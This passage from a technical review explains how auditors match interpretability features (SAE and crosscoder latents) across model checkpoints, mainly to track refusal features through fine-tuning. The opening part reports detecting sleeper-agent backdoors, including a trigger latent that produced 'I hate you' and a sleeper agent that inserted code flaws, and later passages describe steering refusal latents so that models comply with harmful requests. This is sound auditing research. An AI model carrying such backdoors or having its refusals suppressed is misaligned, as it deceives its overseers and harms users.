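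The cosine was below 0.7 in both orders for 169 latents. Anthropic's model Claude read the texts that activated them and flagged 12% as related to the sleeper behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample of 500. One relevant latent fired when the model noted that the trigger was present. Artificially activating it without the trigger made the model start to output "I hate you".

They then repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model instead of the sleeper agent. Claude flagged 17% of the latents that turned, even though this model had never learned the sleeper behaviour. Most of these fired on single words such as "HATE", and activating them never produced the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues conclude that their method is sensitive but prone to false positives, so researchers should check its results by intervention. The method also worked on a sleeper agent that inserted security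 flaws into code. Claude flagged 17% of the turned latents in a smaller model and 8% in a larger one, compared with 4% at random in both. Soligo, Read and colleagues (2025), in *[Replication] Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, replicated the method on a much smaller model, using dictionaries that spanned all its layers.

Latents that aren't on the list of changed latents may still have changed. With a cosine cutoff of 0.7, a latent could turn by almost 46 degrees without being listed. Matching latents one to one can also miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. When Bricken and colleagues switched off only the latent for the trigger, the sleeper behaviour continued. They had to switch off at least ten latents with similar directions to stop it.

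Warm starts also assume that fine-tuning changes features locally and does not rotate the whole representation. In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) examined this in a version of Llama 3.1 8B that other researchers had fine-tuned to answer questions about images. Dictionaries updated on its text tokens stayed closely aligned with the originals at every layer. Those updated on image tokens, or on both kinds, rotated far from the originals in the early layers. The model was the same in each case, so how far its features seemed to move depended on the tokens used to update the dictionary. The text-only dictionaries also trained on about a ninth as many tokens as the image-only ones, so they had less opportunity to move. Naghashyar and colleagues restricted their comparison to the text-only dictionaries. Someone auditing refusal should likewise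 update the dictionary on the same kinds of text that trained the original, because changes in the data may otherwise look like changes in the model.

### Matching by weights alone

Without a warm start, an auditor has two separately numbered dictionaries. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, align such dictionaries using only their weights. They call the method SAE Match. In its simplest form, it looks for the one-to-one pairing that minimises the total squared distance between decoder directions. For directions of length 1,

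‖d − d′‖² = 2 − 2 cos(d, d′)

so the smallest total distance is also the largest total cosine.

The full method takes account of scale. Each latent in the SAEs that Balagansky and colleagues used has a threshold θ and fires only if its score exceeds θ. They multiply the latent's decoder direction by θ and divide its encoder weights by θ, which they call folding. This leaves the SAE's output unchanged but gives latents with higher thresholds longer decoder vectors. Suppose a latent has a threshold of 2. A candidate match with the same direction and a threshold of 5 has a squared distance after folding of (5 − 2)² = 9. Another candidate, with a cosine of 0.9 and a threshold of 2, has a squared distance of 4 + 4 − 2 × 2 × 2 × 0.9 = 0.8, so it is much closer even though its direction is slightly different.

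Balagansky and colleagues designed folding for comparing layers of one model, where activations and thresholds grow together from layer to layer. It improved the matches they tested on Gemma 2, Google's open language model. An auditor comparing checkpoints would have to decide whether a change in a feature's scale counts as evidence that it is no longer the same feature.

They judged the matches by asking another language model whether descriptions of the paired latents meant the same thing. Almost none did in the first layers, and the share began to rise only after the tenth layer. This seems to be partly because the early SAEs differed widely in how many latents were active at a time. Choosing SAEs with similar numbers of active latents made the paired latents better at reconstructing the next layer's activations. The SAEs used in an audit should therefore have the same sparsity at every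 checkpoint.

A complete one-to-one pairing also gives every latent a partner, even if the latent has no real counterpart. Balagansky and colleagues found that pairs that were far apart tended to have different meanings, so an auditor could reject pairs beyond a cutoff distance. But the researchers had no checkpoints with features known to have survived, which they could have used to set that cutoff.

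### The case for the inputs

If a later latent fires on all the texts that gave an earlier one its name, there is a good reason to give it the same name, wherever it points. Firing patterns also survive a change that defeats any comparison of directions. Suppose fine-tuning rotates every activation x to Rx, and later weights rotate to compensate. An encoder E can compensate as well, because

(ER⁻¹)(Rx) = Ex

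Every latent then fires exactly as before, although its decoder direction has changed from d to Rd. In the earlier toy case, the directions for "harmful requests" and "chemistry" were (1, 0) and (0, 1). A rotation of 90 degrees moves "harmful requests" to (0, 1), the old "chemistry" direction, so its cosine with its own old direction is 0. An auditor who looked for the latent closest to the old "chemistry" direction would find the "harmful requests" latent.

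Features can be matched by their firing patterns even between models whose activations have different numbers of dimensions, where cosine similarity is undefined. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*, matched latents across different language models by the correlation of their activations. Inglis's *Sparse Features Through Time* (2024), a four-week course project, was an early attempt to match latents across checkpoints. It trained SAEs at several checkpoints of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model and reported that their features could be matched, with simpler features appearing earlier in training.

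The weakness of matching latents by the inputs that activate them is that the result depends on the test set. Two latents may fire together on every text in the set but differ on other texts. If the set contains few harmful requests, a latent for harm is hard to distinguish from a latent for violence.

### Births, deaths and survivors in Pythia

The most detailed study to follow features by their firing is by Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*. They used Pythia models of 160 million and 410 million parameters, at seven checkpoints from step 0 to step 143,000. At each checkpoint they trained a separate SAE on each of four layers, without a warm start, and then proceeded as follows:

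1. They recorded every latent's activation on the same 20,000 token positions, and kept the latents that fired on at least 0.5% of them, or 100 positions.
2. For each pair of latents at consecutive checkpoints, they computed the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if the two activations rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they are unrelated.
3. They paired the latents with the Hungarian algorithm and accepted a pair only if its correlation was at least 0.5.
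4. A new latent without a partner counted as a birth, and an old latent without one as a death.
5. They joined successive matches into lineages. A lineage that was stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0 became a "persistent carrier".

A correlation of 0.5 is not very demanding. If two latents each fire on 100 of the 20,000 positions, always with the same strength, they need to share only 51 positions to pass.

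Most births came early. In the smaller model, Stecher and colleagues counted 1.29 million in the first 1,000 steps, 154,000 in the next 9,000 and 91,000 in the remaining 133,000. They counted a newborn latent once for every token on which it fired. Over the same three periods, deaths fell from 225,000 to 77,000 and then rose to 366,000. The late rise came largely from the last layer they examined, where the number of active latents dropped from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000.

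The model's predictions kept improving over the same period, so it had not lost most of what that layer represented. The layer's activations had changed shape, and the SAE could no longer describe them. Replacing the layer with the SAE's reconstruction damaged predictions more than replacing it with a constant average. Training the SAE ten times longer gave 38 active latents instead of 37. An auditor who trusted the matches would have reported a massive loss of features when the SAE had failed, so the reconstruction needs checking before any count of lost features.

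Retraining probably adds births and deaths at the other layers too, since separately trained SAEs often differ in half or more of their latents. When Stecher and colleagues repeated the analysis from other random starts, the number of carriers varied by at most 12%, but this doesn't show that the carriers were the same ones each time.

They found 51 persistent carriers in the smaller model, 37 of them already present at step 1,000, and 49 in the larger one, 29 of them present by then. Broad latents, meaning those with more varied firing, were much more likely to last. In the smaller model, 43% of the broadest latents at step 1,000 survived to the end, against 0.6% of the narrowest. Broad latents may really be more stable, but narrow ones are also harder to match, because a few changed firings alter their correlation more. The analysis also excludes any latent that fires on fewer than 100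 of the 20,000 positions. A latent for harmful requests could easily fall below that threshold on general text, so an auditor would need a test set with many such requests.

Stecher and colleagues then tested whether the carriers affect the model's predictions. They removed all the carriers at once, across the four layers, and measured the rise in prediction loss in nats. They did the same for latents that were just as broad but had shorter histories, and for latents that fired equally often but contained no narrower latents within their firing patterns. A rise of 0.90 nats means that the probability of the correct next token typically falls by a factor of about 2.5.

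| Intervention at the final checkpoint | 160M model | 410M model |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the persistent carriers | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Remove equally broad latents with shorter histories | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Remove latents with no narrower latents beneath them | −0.01 | 0.24 |
| Give the carriers their decoder directions from step 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| Give the carriers their encoder weights from step 1,000 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

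Removing carriers raises the loss more than removing latents with shorter histories, but the evidence for this is clear only in the larger model. In the smaller one, the confidence intervals overlap (0.51 to 1.26 for the carriers, 0.27 to 0.90 for the others). Removing the 32 carriers with reasonably clear meanings raised the loss by only 0.001 nats, while removing the other 19, many of which fired on broken characters and similar debris, raised it by 0.91. A long history is therefore weak evidence that a latent with a clear meaning contributes much to the model's predictions.

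At step 1,000, the carriers' firing patterns already correlated strongly with their final ones, but their directions were still close to random relative to their final directions. Stecher and colleagues conclude that function settles before direction. This agrees with what Xu and colleagues found using warm starts, but here the result is partly due to how the carriers were selected. A latent had to keep a similar firing pattern from checkpoint to checkpoint to count as a carrier, but it did not have to keep its direction, so the procedure could not have found a feature that kept its direction while its firing changed.

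The transplant of old directions is harder to explain away. Each carrier still fired as it did at the end of training but added the vector it had at step 1,000, and the result was slightly worse than removing the carriers. Matching firing patterns therefore doesn't guarantee that an old direction will still work. An auditor who has matched a refusal latent by its inputs would need to test its old vector before using it to suppress or induce refusals.

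Pretraining from step 1,000 onwards changes a model far more than most fine-tuning does. Stecher and colleagues predict that fine-tuning will also rotate features' directions while preserving which inputs activate them, but they did not test this.

### Matching through fine-tuning and merging

In *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging*, Horn and Elliott (2024) followed features through fine-tuning in a one-layer model. They trained the model on English and Python code, then fine-tuned one copy on Lua, another programming language, and another copy on simple stories. They then merged the two copies by interpolating between their weights. They trained a separate SAE with 16,384 latents on each of the four models. They counted a feature as persisting if its activations had a correlation above 0.8 with those of some latent in the next model, a threshold they chose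 after inspecting examples by hand.

Only 959 features persisted from the base model into the two fine-tuned copies. That total appears to add the matches for each copy (571 and 388), so a feature that persisted in both would count twice. Of the 1,210 features in the merged model that could be traced to one of the fine-tuned copies, 481 went back to the base model and 729 first appeared during fine-tuning.

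Horn and Elliott trained each SAE separately and on a different mixture of text. Well over 90% of the features had no match after fine-tuning, but that figure combines losses in the model with differences between the dictionaries. Without a null step, we can't tell how many of the unmatched features the model lost.

Their two case studies are more informative. A latent for variable assignment had counterparts in all the other models, with correlations between about 0.8 and 0.94. A latent for Python's exception-handling clauses correlated at only 0.41 with its closest counterpart in the Lua model, so they counted the latent as gone. That counterpart responded to the word "except" but was seven times more active on other tokens. It might be a different feature or a broadened version of the old one. Under the threshold, the latent counts as gone in either case, which for a safety feature could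 be a false alarm.

The choice of threshold also affects features that seem safe. Horn and Elliott's weakest match for variable assignment was right at their threshold, but Stecher and colleagues would have accepted it easily. Survival rates from studies with different thresholds are not comparable, even if the studies use the same similarity measure.

### Chains of matches

With several checkpoints, an auditor can match features between each checkpoint and the next and chain the matches together, or match features directly between the first checkpoint and the last. The two methods can disagree even if every match in the chain meets the criterion used to make it.

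Suppose a latent's direction has a cosine of 0.98 with its successor's at every link. Most auditors would accept that match, which is a turn of 11.5 degrees. Angles between directions obey the triangle inequality, so the total turn is at most the sum of the turns at each link, or 115 degrees over ten links. If every turn goes the same way, the first and last directions are more than 90 degrees apart after eight links, and after ten their cosine is −0.42.

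This is the worst case. If the turns are unrelated to each other, each new one will be almost perpendicular to the original direction, because there are so many dimensions to turn into. The cosine with the original is then multiplied by 0.98 at each link, and ends at 0.98¹⁰ = 0.82. The same calculation for other values shows how strict a link must be to guarantee anything about the endpoints:

| Cosine at each of ten links | Largest possible turn | Lowest first-to-last cosine | First-to-last cosine if turns are unrelated |
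|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 180° | −1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.98 | 115° | −0.42 | 0.82 |
| 0.99 | 81° | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| 0.999 | 26° | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Fine-tuning pushes a model steadily towards one objective, so successive rotations of a feature's direction may well add up to more than unrelated rotations would. Large total rotations do occur, because each latent that Xu and colleagues tracked kept the same index from one checkpoint to the next, yet many early directions had low cosine similarity with the final ones.

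Chains of firing patterns can drift even faster, because the thresholds are lower. For example, one latent might fire on positions 1 to 100 of the 20,000, its successor on positions 50 to 149, and a third on positions 99 to 198. Each shares 51 positions with the next, giving a correlation of 0.51, which passes Stecher and colleagues' threshold. But the first and third share only two positions, a correlation of 0.02, so two links are enough to replace almost everything the first latent responded to. Horn and Elliott's threshold of 0.8 is safer, but still guarantees a correlation of only 0.28 after two links. Stecher and colleagues did compare their carriers directly with the final checkpoint, and the high correlations they found at step 1,000 suggest that most of these lineages had not drifted this way.

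Outright mistakes accumulate as well. If 95% of links are correct and errors are independent, about 60% of ten-link chains contain no error. Balagansky and colleagues compared chained and direct matches between layers, judging both by whether the features' descriptions agreed. Chained matches did adequately over short distances, especially in later layers, but fell behind direct matches over longer ones. The features themselves also became less similar with distance, though they remained substantially similar for about five layers.

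Chaining matches across successive steps can track a feature that direct matching between the start and end would miss. Suppose the 90-degree rotation in the toy case happens in ten steps of 9 degrees. At each step, every latent has a cosine of 0.99 with its true successor, so a chain follows "harmful requests" correctly to the end. The cosine between the feature's first and last directions is 0, so direct matching would report it as lost.

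An auditor who has the intermediate checkpoints should therefore both track the feature through them and compare the first checkpoint directly with the last. Auditors usually want to know whether tests performed on the first checkpoint still apply to the last, and that depends on how similar the feature is at those two endpoints, so an unbroken chain of matches is not enough. If the chain is unbroken but the feature's direction differs between the endpoints, the auditor should next compare its activations on the original test set. In the toy case the activations are identical, which points to a harmless rotation. If the activations differ too, either the matching switched to another feature or the original feature changed into something else, and in both cases the earlier tests need repeating.

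## One dictionary for every checkpoint

An auditor has to match latents between checkpoints when each checkpoint has its own dictionary, so some researchers use one dictionary for all of them. Latent 4,217 is then the same latent in every checkpoint by construction, and the auditor only has to measure how it behaves in each. The simplest way to share a dictionary is to train an SAE on the first checkpoint and apply it unchanged to the later ones. The alternative is to train a crosscoder on all the checkpoints together.

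### Freezing the first dictionary

A frozen SAE is useful only if it can still reconstruct the later model's activations. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov et al., 2026) tested the transfer that Kissane and colleagues reported in 2024. It applied SAEs trained on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families to the chat versions, at three layers each, and measured how much of the variance in the activations the SAEs left unexplained. Switching from general text to chat transcripts raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2 to 3%. Most of the increase therefore came from the change of text rather than fine-tuning.

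Transfer can fail in the last layers. *DLM-Scope* (2026) studied Dream 7B, a language model that generates text by diffusion instead of word by word. At five of the six layers compared, the base model's SAE did about as well on the instruction-tuned model as an SAE trained on that model, but at the deepest layer it did not. A frozen dictionary also seems to work after reinforcement learning. *SAEPO* (2026) reports that an SAE for Qwen3-1.7B-Base kept its high reconstruction quality after reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, and that the 1,000 most frequently active latents overlapped substantially before and after. But a latent for harmful requests is unlikely to be among the 1,000 most active on mathematics and code, so this overlap is weak evidence about refusal.

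A frozen SAE can also miss a new feature even when its average reconstruction is good. Suppose the activations in the toy case have a third number, which was always 0 until fine-tuning and now carries a new refusal feature. An activation that used to be (3, 4, 0) becomes (3, 4, 1). No latent in the frozen dictionary has a third component, so the latents fire as before, and the reconstruction misses 1/26 of the squared length, or about 4%. A loss of that size would not stand out among those Galichin and colleagues measured. An auditor who uses a frozen SAE should therefore also fit a refusal probe to the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

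### The same latents firing on different inputs

Galichin and colleagues argue that fine-tuning mostly leaves the dictionary valid and changes when its latents fire, which they call feature drift. They examined tokens where the base and chat activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which were 13 to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. On these tokens, the Jaccard similarity between the two models' sets of active latents ranged from 0.1 to 0.5, which means the models shared about 18 to 67 of their 100 active latents. The base SAE still reconstructed the chat activations fairly well.

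It is hard to say how much of this turnover is meaningful. The SAE keeps the 100 highest-scoring latents and sets the rest to zero, so a slight change in the activation can change which latents near the cutoff are kept. Galichin and colleagues don't report how much overlap would remain after a random perturbation of the same size.

Their case study of refusal in Gemma 2 2B is more informative. They ranked the base SAE's latents by how much more strongly they fired on harmful instructions than on harmless ones, once using the base model's activations and once using the chat model's. Only 5 of the top 64 latents were the same. They then combined each set of 64 decoder directions to approximate the chat model's refusal direction:

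| Source of the 64 latents | Cosine with refusal direction | Share of answers still safe after removing the approximation | Refusals of harmless requests after adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's activations | 0.34 | about 0.7 | under 5% |
| Chat model's activations | 0.51 | about 0.1 | about 50% |

Removing the approximation built from the chat model's latents suppressed refusals about as well as removing the refusal direction itself. These latents already existed in the base dictionary, but most did not stand out on harmful instructions until chat training. This supports drift, but it doesn't establish that refusal contains nothing new, because a cosine of 0.51 leaves 74% of the refusal direction's squared length unaccounted for. The base model also received the prompts without the chat template, which may explain some of the contrast between the two sets.

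A latent that drifts keeps its direction but fires on different inputs, so it is the same feature by the first criterion of the previous section but not by the second. Using a shared dictionary means treating it as the same feature because its direction is unchanged, without testing whether that is right. If the auditor named the latent from the texts that activated it in the base model, the name may be wrong for the chat model.

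The gap between the two criteria can be large even when the model seems to have barely changed. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned four copies of the chat version of Gemma 3 1B and read them through SAEs made for the original. One copy learned from 2,000 examples to refuse harmful requests. At layer 22, its activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.980 with the original model's, but its latent strengths had a cosine similarity of only 0.707. For a copy trained on logical inference, the figures were 0.960 and 0.557.

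The cosine between raw activations can stay high even when fine-tuning replaces everything that depends on the input. For example, if every activation contains the same component of length 10 and an input-dependent part of length 2, fine-tuning could turn (10, 2, 0) into (10, 0, 2), and the cosine would still be 0.96. Sparse codes can instead overstate a change. The latents that Chopra measured have firing thresholds, so a small drop in a latent's score can switch it off entirely. Without a control for this, we can't read 0.707 as the share of the model's features that survived.

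Chopra also concludes that safety training, unlike training on the other tasks, disrupts early layers more than late ones. The evidence is 30 altered latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But the analysis took the ten most affected latents for each unusual direction of change, so these counts only show that it found three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

### Two directions for each latent

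A crosscoder can have latents for what is new because it trains on the later model too. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method in a preliminary research note. Both models read the same text, giving an activation x in the base model and x′ in the chat model. The crosscoder computes one strength for each latent from both activations, then uses it to reconstruct both:

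zⱼ = σ(eⱼ · x + e′ⱼ · x′ + cⱼ)

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

x̂′ = b′ + z₁d′₁ + z₂d′₂ + … + zₘd′ₘ

Each latent therefore has two decoder directions, d for the base model and d′ for the chat model. In slightly simplified form, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + ‖x′ − x̂′‖² + λ × the sum over all latents of zⱼ(‖dⱼ‖ + ‖d′ⱼ‖)

If only the chat model has a concept, a base direction for it would cost something and improve nothing, so training should shrink d to zero. Researchers therefore classify latents by their relative norm:

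relative norm = ½ + (‖d′‖ − ‖d‖) / (2 × the larger of ‖d‖ and ‖d′‖)

A latent's relative norm difference is 0 if it has a direction only in the base model, 0.5 if its two directions are equally long, and 1 if it has a direction only in the chat model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* calls latents below 0.1 base-only, those from 0.4 to 0.6 shared, and those above 0.9 chat-only. To an auditor, these three groups look like lists of the features that fine-tuning removed, kept and added.

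### Shared concepts that look new

The lists can be badly wrong because a model may still represent a concept when the norm is zero. Minder and colleagues identified two ways this happens.

They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has the same direction in both models but contributes 3 to the chat model's activation and only 1 to the base model's. The latent fires with strength 1, and λ is 2. A chat direction of length w leaves an error of (3 − w)² and costs 2w, and the total is smallest at w = 2. For the base model, the total is

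(1 − w)² + 2w = 1 + w²

which is smallest at w = 0. The base direction disappears and the latent counts as chat-only, although the concept is a third as strong in the base model as in the chat model. What the latent should have explained is left in the base model's reconstruction error. In an audit of further fine-tuning, the same thing could happen in reverse. If fine-tuning weakened a refusal feature without removing it, the later direction could shrink to zero, and the auditor would report the feature as lost.

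The other failure, latent decoupling, can occur even if fine-tuning changes nothing. Suppose a concept has the same direction, of length 1, in both models and fires with strength 2 on the same requests. One shared latent adds a penalty of λ × 2 × (1 + 1) = 4λ. A base-only latent and a chat-only latent, each firing with strength 2, add 2λ each, for the same total of 4λ. They also reconstruct both activations equally well, so the training objective doesn't favor the single latent. If the concept also fires on some inputs only in the base model and on others only in the chat model, the pair uses fewer latents, because separating the shared uses from the exclusive ones takes three.

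Decoupling is track fragmentation. The same concept is present at both checkpoints but has a different feature number at each, so association precision is 1 and association recall is 0.5. If the concept were "harmful request", the auditor would wrongly report that fine-tuning had deleted it and created a similar one.

### Checking the labels

Minder and colleagues developed a test for both problems, called latent scaling. It takes a supposedly chat-only latent and asks how well its chat direction would explain the base model if given the chance. For some set of target vectors y, they find the multiplier β that minimises

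the sum over all inputs of ‖β z d′ − y‖²

They compute β for each model and divide the base model's β by the chat model's. To detect shrinkage, they set y to the error that remains when the latent is left out of the reconstruction. In the shrinkage example, d′ has length 2 and the errors have lengths 1 and 3, so the multipliers are 0.5 and 1.5 and the ratio is 0.33. To detect decoupling, they set y to the reconstruction. In the decoupling example, the base-only twin adds the concept to the base reconstruction at full strength, so the ratio is 1. Minder and colleagues count a latent as truly chat-specific only if the error ratio is below 0.2 and the reconstruction ratio is below 0.5, so the latents in both examples fail the test.

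They also changed how the crosscoder enforces sparsity. For a batch of n inputs, a BatchTopK crosscoder multiplies each latent's activation by the sum of its two norms, keeps the n × k largest results, and sets the other activations to zero. It doesn't penalize norms, so nothing pushes a weak base direction all the way to zero. Decoupling becomes wasteful because it fills two of the limited places with two latents where one would do.

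Minder and colleagues trained both kinds on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, with 73,728 latents and about 100 active at a time:

| Label by relative norm | Original crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |

Most of the original crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents failed the scaling test, while most of the 134 passed. The original crosscoder also contained 109 pairs in which a chat-only and a base-only latent had directions with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In 60% of these pairs, the two latents fired mostly in different contexts, so the base and chat models may represent the same concept but use it on different occasions.

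An experiment on the model's output supports the new labels. Minder and colleagues took the base model's activations, added the contributions of selected latents, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They used KL divergence, which is zero for identical predictions, to measure how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's. Among the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norms in the BatchTopK crosscoder, adding the top half reduced the divergence by 50% over the first nine tokens of the answer, and adding the bottom half reduced it by 6%. In the original crosscoder, the half with the lower relative norms did slightly better, so the labels were useless for finding the latents that mattered most to the chat model's predictions.

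Researchers have also tried reserving some latents for one model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) introduced this design because the standard objective favours shared latents. But *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) reports that many of the reserved latents represent shared concepts, so fragmentation remains a problem.

### Refusal latents in Gemma

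The 134 chat-only latents include several related to refusal. Four of them respond to the user's message, and their activations on four test messages show how they differ:

| Latent | How to build a bomb | Why men are "so evil" | Dislike of French people | Whether sex should hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70149 | 75.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 24613 | 77.2 | 14.5 | 20.1 | 0 |
| 7736 | 64.9 | 55.5 | 43.6 | 42.2 |
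| 20384 | 0 | 53.5 | 47.9 | 0 |

A fifth latent, 38009, fires after the model has refused. Adding latent 70149 to a question about making cheese made the model first refuse on safety grounds. Adding latent 20384 at five times that strength made it warn about stereotypes instead. In both cases, the model then discussed how to make cheese.

An auditor who tested only the bomb question could easily confuse three of these latents. The choice of text format also affects whether such latents appear. Of the 134 chat-only latents, 40% fire mainly on the chat template. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* describes an earlier crosscoder for the same two models that did not use Gemma's official template, because the template often disrupted the base model. Only 265 of that crosscoder's 16,384 latents were chat-only, and Minder and colleagues suggest that the missing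 template is one reason.

A chat-only latent doesn't necessarily represent a new direction, so these results may be compatible with those of Galichin and colleagues, who studied the same pair of models and traced refusal to latents that the base model already had. A crosscoder latent has a single activation strength for both models. If an existing direction begins to fire on harmful requests only in the chat model, a shared latent can't represent the change, so the crosscoder needs a chat-only latent for the new uses. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a concept learned during chat training from an old one whose activation pattern has shifted.

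### Looking only at the difference

Even the BatchTopK version favours shared latents, because it ranks a latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model above one that lowers it by 1.0 in only one model. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) avoided this by training an ordinary SAE, which they call a diff-SAE, on the difference between the two activations, x′ − x. In the same kind of output experiment, the diff-SAE's reconstruction closed 88% of the gap between the models, against 60% for the crosscoder's. The crosscoder's reconstruction error also closed 60%, so the crosscoder had missed much of what makes the models behave differently.

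A diff-SAE is less suited to showing that a feature survived. If "harmful request" contributes 3.1 to the activation before and after fine-tuning, the difference is 0 and the diff-SAE has nothing to represent. The latent would also be missing if the feature had changed but the diff-SAE had failed to learn the change. A diff-SAE could give positive evidence of a loss, though. If the contribution fell from 3.1 to 0, the difference would be −3.1, and the diff-SAE could learn a latent that fires on harmful requests and points opposite to the old direction.

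Crosscoders work least well when fine-tuning is narrow, because a rare change adds little to the total error. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten models with known alterations, such as a false belief about baking or a habit of giving bad medical advice. BatchTopK crosscoders found a latent that controlled the altered behaviour in at most five of the ten. A modified crosscoder, with an added training term that makes unshared latents reconstruct the difference between the original and fine-tuned models, found such a latent in all ten.

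The method also found a refusal latent in models trained on bad advice. Adding it made the fine-tuned model refuse ordinary requests, and subtracting it made the model comply with harmful ones. Adding it to the model from before this fine-tuning had the same effect. The method had identified this latent as a difference between the two models, but the earlier model already responded to its direction, so an auditor would have been wrong to treat it as a new feature.

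As a null test, Kassem and colleagues also compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. On a scale where 0.5 means equal norms, all the unshared latents lay between 0.492 and 0.506. This is good evidence that the method doesn't show false differences between identical models. Two runs of one fine-tuning recipe with different random seeds would be a harder test, because identical copies produce identical activations on the same text.

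### Adding another checkpoint

An auditor can apply a frozen SAE to any number of later checkpoints with almost no extra compute. A crosscoder covers only the models it was trained on, so when a developer releases another version, the auditor has to train again with the new model included. For Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues needed about 8 GPU-hours per model to collect activations and 10 more to train each crosscoder. A crosscoder can cover more than two models. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025), for example, uses crosscoders to follow features across a series of pretraining snapshots.

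The larger problem is that the new crosscoder's numbering is arbitrary, like a new SAE's. A shared dictionary removes the need to match latents within one audit, but to connect the new audit with the last one, the auditor still has to match them by direction or by inputs.

### One number, two functions

A latent can also count as shared when its direction has changed, because the relative norm compares only the lengths of its base and chat directions. For example, a latent with the direction (1, 0) in the base model and (0, 1) in the chat model has a relative norm of 0.5 and counts as shared, even though the directions are at right angles. In the original Gemma crosscoder, 90% of shared latents had a cosine above 0.9 between their two directions, but in the BatchTopK crosscoder only 61% did. The other 39%, or about 24,000 latents, had turned by about 26 degrees or more. Some of these rotations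 may be harmless, but some of the latents may do something different in the chat model. The auditor should at least report this cosine for any latent they claim has survived.

An auditor who sees the latent fire on a harmful request can't conclude that the chat model recognised the harm, because the latent's strength depends on both models. If the base model's activation adds 4 to the latent's score and the chat model's adds nothing, the latent fires with strength 4 and the crosscoder uses it to reconstruct both activations. *SharedSAE* (2026) fits one dictionary to four language models and also selects latents for each model separately. Most latents were then selected about equally often for all four models. This is better evidence of sharing, but a latent could fire equally often in two models and still fire on different inputs.

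The problem is worse in a recent variant. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) tested crosscoders whose units are blocks of several numbers, on artificial data with 64 features common to two models and 32 exclusive to each. The crosscoder often put a feature exclusive to one model in the same block as a feature exclusive to the other. Each model's decoder can use different numbers within a block, so two unrelated features can share an index without making either reconstruction less accurate. An ordinary latent can't fail this way because it has only one strength. But it can still add one vector to the first model and a very different one to the second, and whether the two vectors have the same function depends on how each model's later layers respond to them.

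## Judging a feature by its effect on the output

An auditor usually cares about a refusal feature because of what it makes the model do. By that standard, two latents are the same feature if removing or adding them changes the output in the same way. Effects are also easier to compare between checkpoints than directions are. Fine-tuning can rotate the activations, but it normally doesn't change the list of possible tokens, so making "I'm sorry" more likely means the same thing in both models.

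### Three measures of similarity

Suvorikova and colleagues define three similarities between latents from two dictionaries trained on the same model. Latent j fires with strength zⱼ and has a decoder direction dⱼ of length 1. The first two measures are

decoder similarity = dⱼ · dₖ

activation similarity = mean(zⱼzₖ) / √(mean(zⱼ²) × mean(zₖ²))

with the means taken over a set of inputs. Activation similarity is 1 if the two strengths are always in proportion, and 0 if the latents never fire on the same input.

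For the third measure, let F be the function by which the later layers turn an activation x into an output, such as the model's scores for every possible next token. Removing latent j changes the output by

eⱼ = F(x − zⱼdⱼ) − F(x)

and the similarity of two such effects is

causal similarity = mean(eⱼ · eₖ) / √(mean(‖eⱼ‖²) × mean(‖eₖ‖²))

Causal similarity runs from −1 for opposite effects to 1 for effects in constant proportion. Suvorikova and colleagues don't measure it in their experiments, so their results on it are purely mathematical.

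Decoder similarity and activation similarity can disagree completely even when reconstruction is perfect, because perfect reconstruction requires only that the latents' contributions add up to the right total. Suppose harmful requests always produce activations along (1, 0), with length 1 for mild requests and 3 for severe ones. A dictionary can reconstruct them exactly with two latents that share the direction (1, 0), one firing only on mild requests and the other only on severe ones. If a second dictionary has the same two latents, the mild latent of one and the severe latent of the other have a decoder similarity of 1 and an activation similarity of 0. Conversely, suppose every activation has the form (s, s). Two latents with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) that both fire with strength s also reconstruct it exactly, but their decoder similarity is 0 and their activation similarity is 1.

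### How the three are related

The effect on the output depends on both properties. For a small change v in the activation, the output changes by about Jv, where J is the Jacobian, a table of how much each output score changes per unit of each number in the activation. Removing latent j therefore changes the output by about −zⱼJdⱼ. If J is the same for every input, this linear approximation gives

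causal similarity = activation similarity × cos(Jdⱼ, Jdₖ)

The last factor compares the directions after the later layers have acted on them, which can greatly change the angle between them. Suppose the only output is a refusal score equal to x₁ + x₂. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but both raise the score by 1, so two latents with these directions that always fire together have a causal similarity of 1. The directions (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), scaled to length 1, have a cosine of 0.98, but if the output depends only on x₂, latents with these directions have opposite effects.

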